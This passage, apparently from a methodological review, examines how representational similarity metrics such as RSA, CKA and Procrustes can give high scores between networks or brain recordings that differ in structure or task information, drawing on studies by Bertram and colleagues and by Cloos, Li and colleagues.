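The digit-recognition experiment by Bertram and colleagues illustrates the opposite error, a high score despite a difference. Researchers usually plot a representation with one point per example, positioned by the units' responses. Bertram and colleagues also plotted what they call an encoding manifold, with one point per unit, positioned by its responses to the examples. This plot shows whether units fall into distinct types or vary continuously.

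The added training objective pulled together units that preferred the same digit. Bertram and colleagues trained 20 networks with it and 20 without, and compared both sets with ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Added objective |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Units in the altered networks responded mostly to a single digit, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another. Behaviour changed much less, with accuracy at about 98 per cent in both groups. On heavily blurred images, accuracy averaged 32 per cent with ordinary training and 28 per cent with the added objective, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

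This insensitivity is partly due to the metrics' invariance to rotations, which can turn units that each respond to one digit into units that respond to several. Soft matching would be a more natural choice for detecting the change, but Bertram and colleagues did not test it. The metrics were not completely insensitive, since CKA with the original network fell to 0.94 when the clustering objective was five times as strong.

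Bertram and colleagues also found that small groups of neurons can reproduce the scores of a whole population. They used recordings of 1,139 neurons from mouse retina and 630 from mouse primary visual cortex. With the best selection method, 5 per cent of the neurons, about 57 from the retina and 31 from the cortex, were enough to score near the maximum. In the retina, such a group can leave out most of the known cell types. However, the recordings covered only 48 combinations of stimulus and direction, and high scores are easier to reach with so few examples.

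A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that two networks use the same circuits, the specific units and connections that carry out a computation. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that encoding manifolds identify circuits either, and they have not yet tested whether differences between manifolds match known differences in circuits.

### Raising a score directly

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked what a representation must contain to get a high score. They gradually adjusted random numbers to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys, until the score was close to 1. Along the way, they tested whether a linear classifier could read out task variables from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

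Scores near 1 did not guarantee that the artificial data encoded these variables as well as the recordings did. This was true of CKA, of regression without a penalty or held-out data, and of cross-validated ridge regression at some penalties. One dataset had 1,080 rows and 448 features, so with unpenalised regression, random numbers would explain about 42 per cent of its variance before any optimisation.

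The weighting of components again explains this. Cloos and colleagues compare a representation with a copy in which one principal component is replaced by noise of equal variance. They show that CKA falls by that component's share of the summed squared variances, and the normalised Procrustes similarity by its share of the variance. As in the earlier example of two networks that shared only their large component, CKA can therefore stay close to 1 even when a task variable encoded only in a small component is lost.

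Cloos and colleagues found that no single threshold for a good score worked across metrics or datasets. In one set of recordings from prefrontal cortex, the score at which the artificial data contained 90 per cent of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric. For Procrustes, that score was about 0.5 in this dataset and 0.8 in recordings from another frontal area.

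Part of this variation comes from the scales. Cloos and colleagues convert the Procrustes similarity c to 1 − 2 arccos(c)/π, which spreads out values near 1. Scores of 0.5 and 0.8 on this scale correspond to similarities of 0.71 and 0.95. The score required on the same metric also differs between datasets, depending on how much variance the task variables account for, and a change of scale cannot explain that difference.

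These experiments used optimised noise rather than trained networks, so they show what kinds of data can score highly but not how often ordinary training produces such cases. The method can still help interpret a trained network's score. Researchers can optimise random data until it reaches the same score against the same recordings, then check which task variables and components it contains. If the optimised data reaches that score without encoding a variable, the score is no evidence that the network encodes it.
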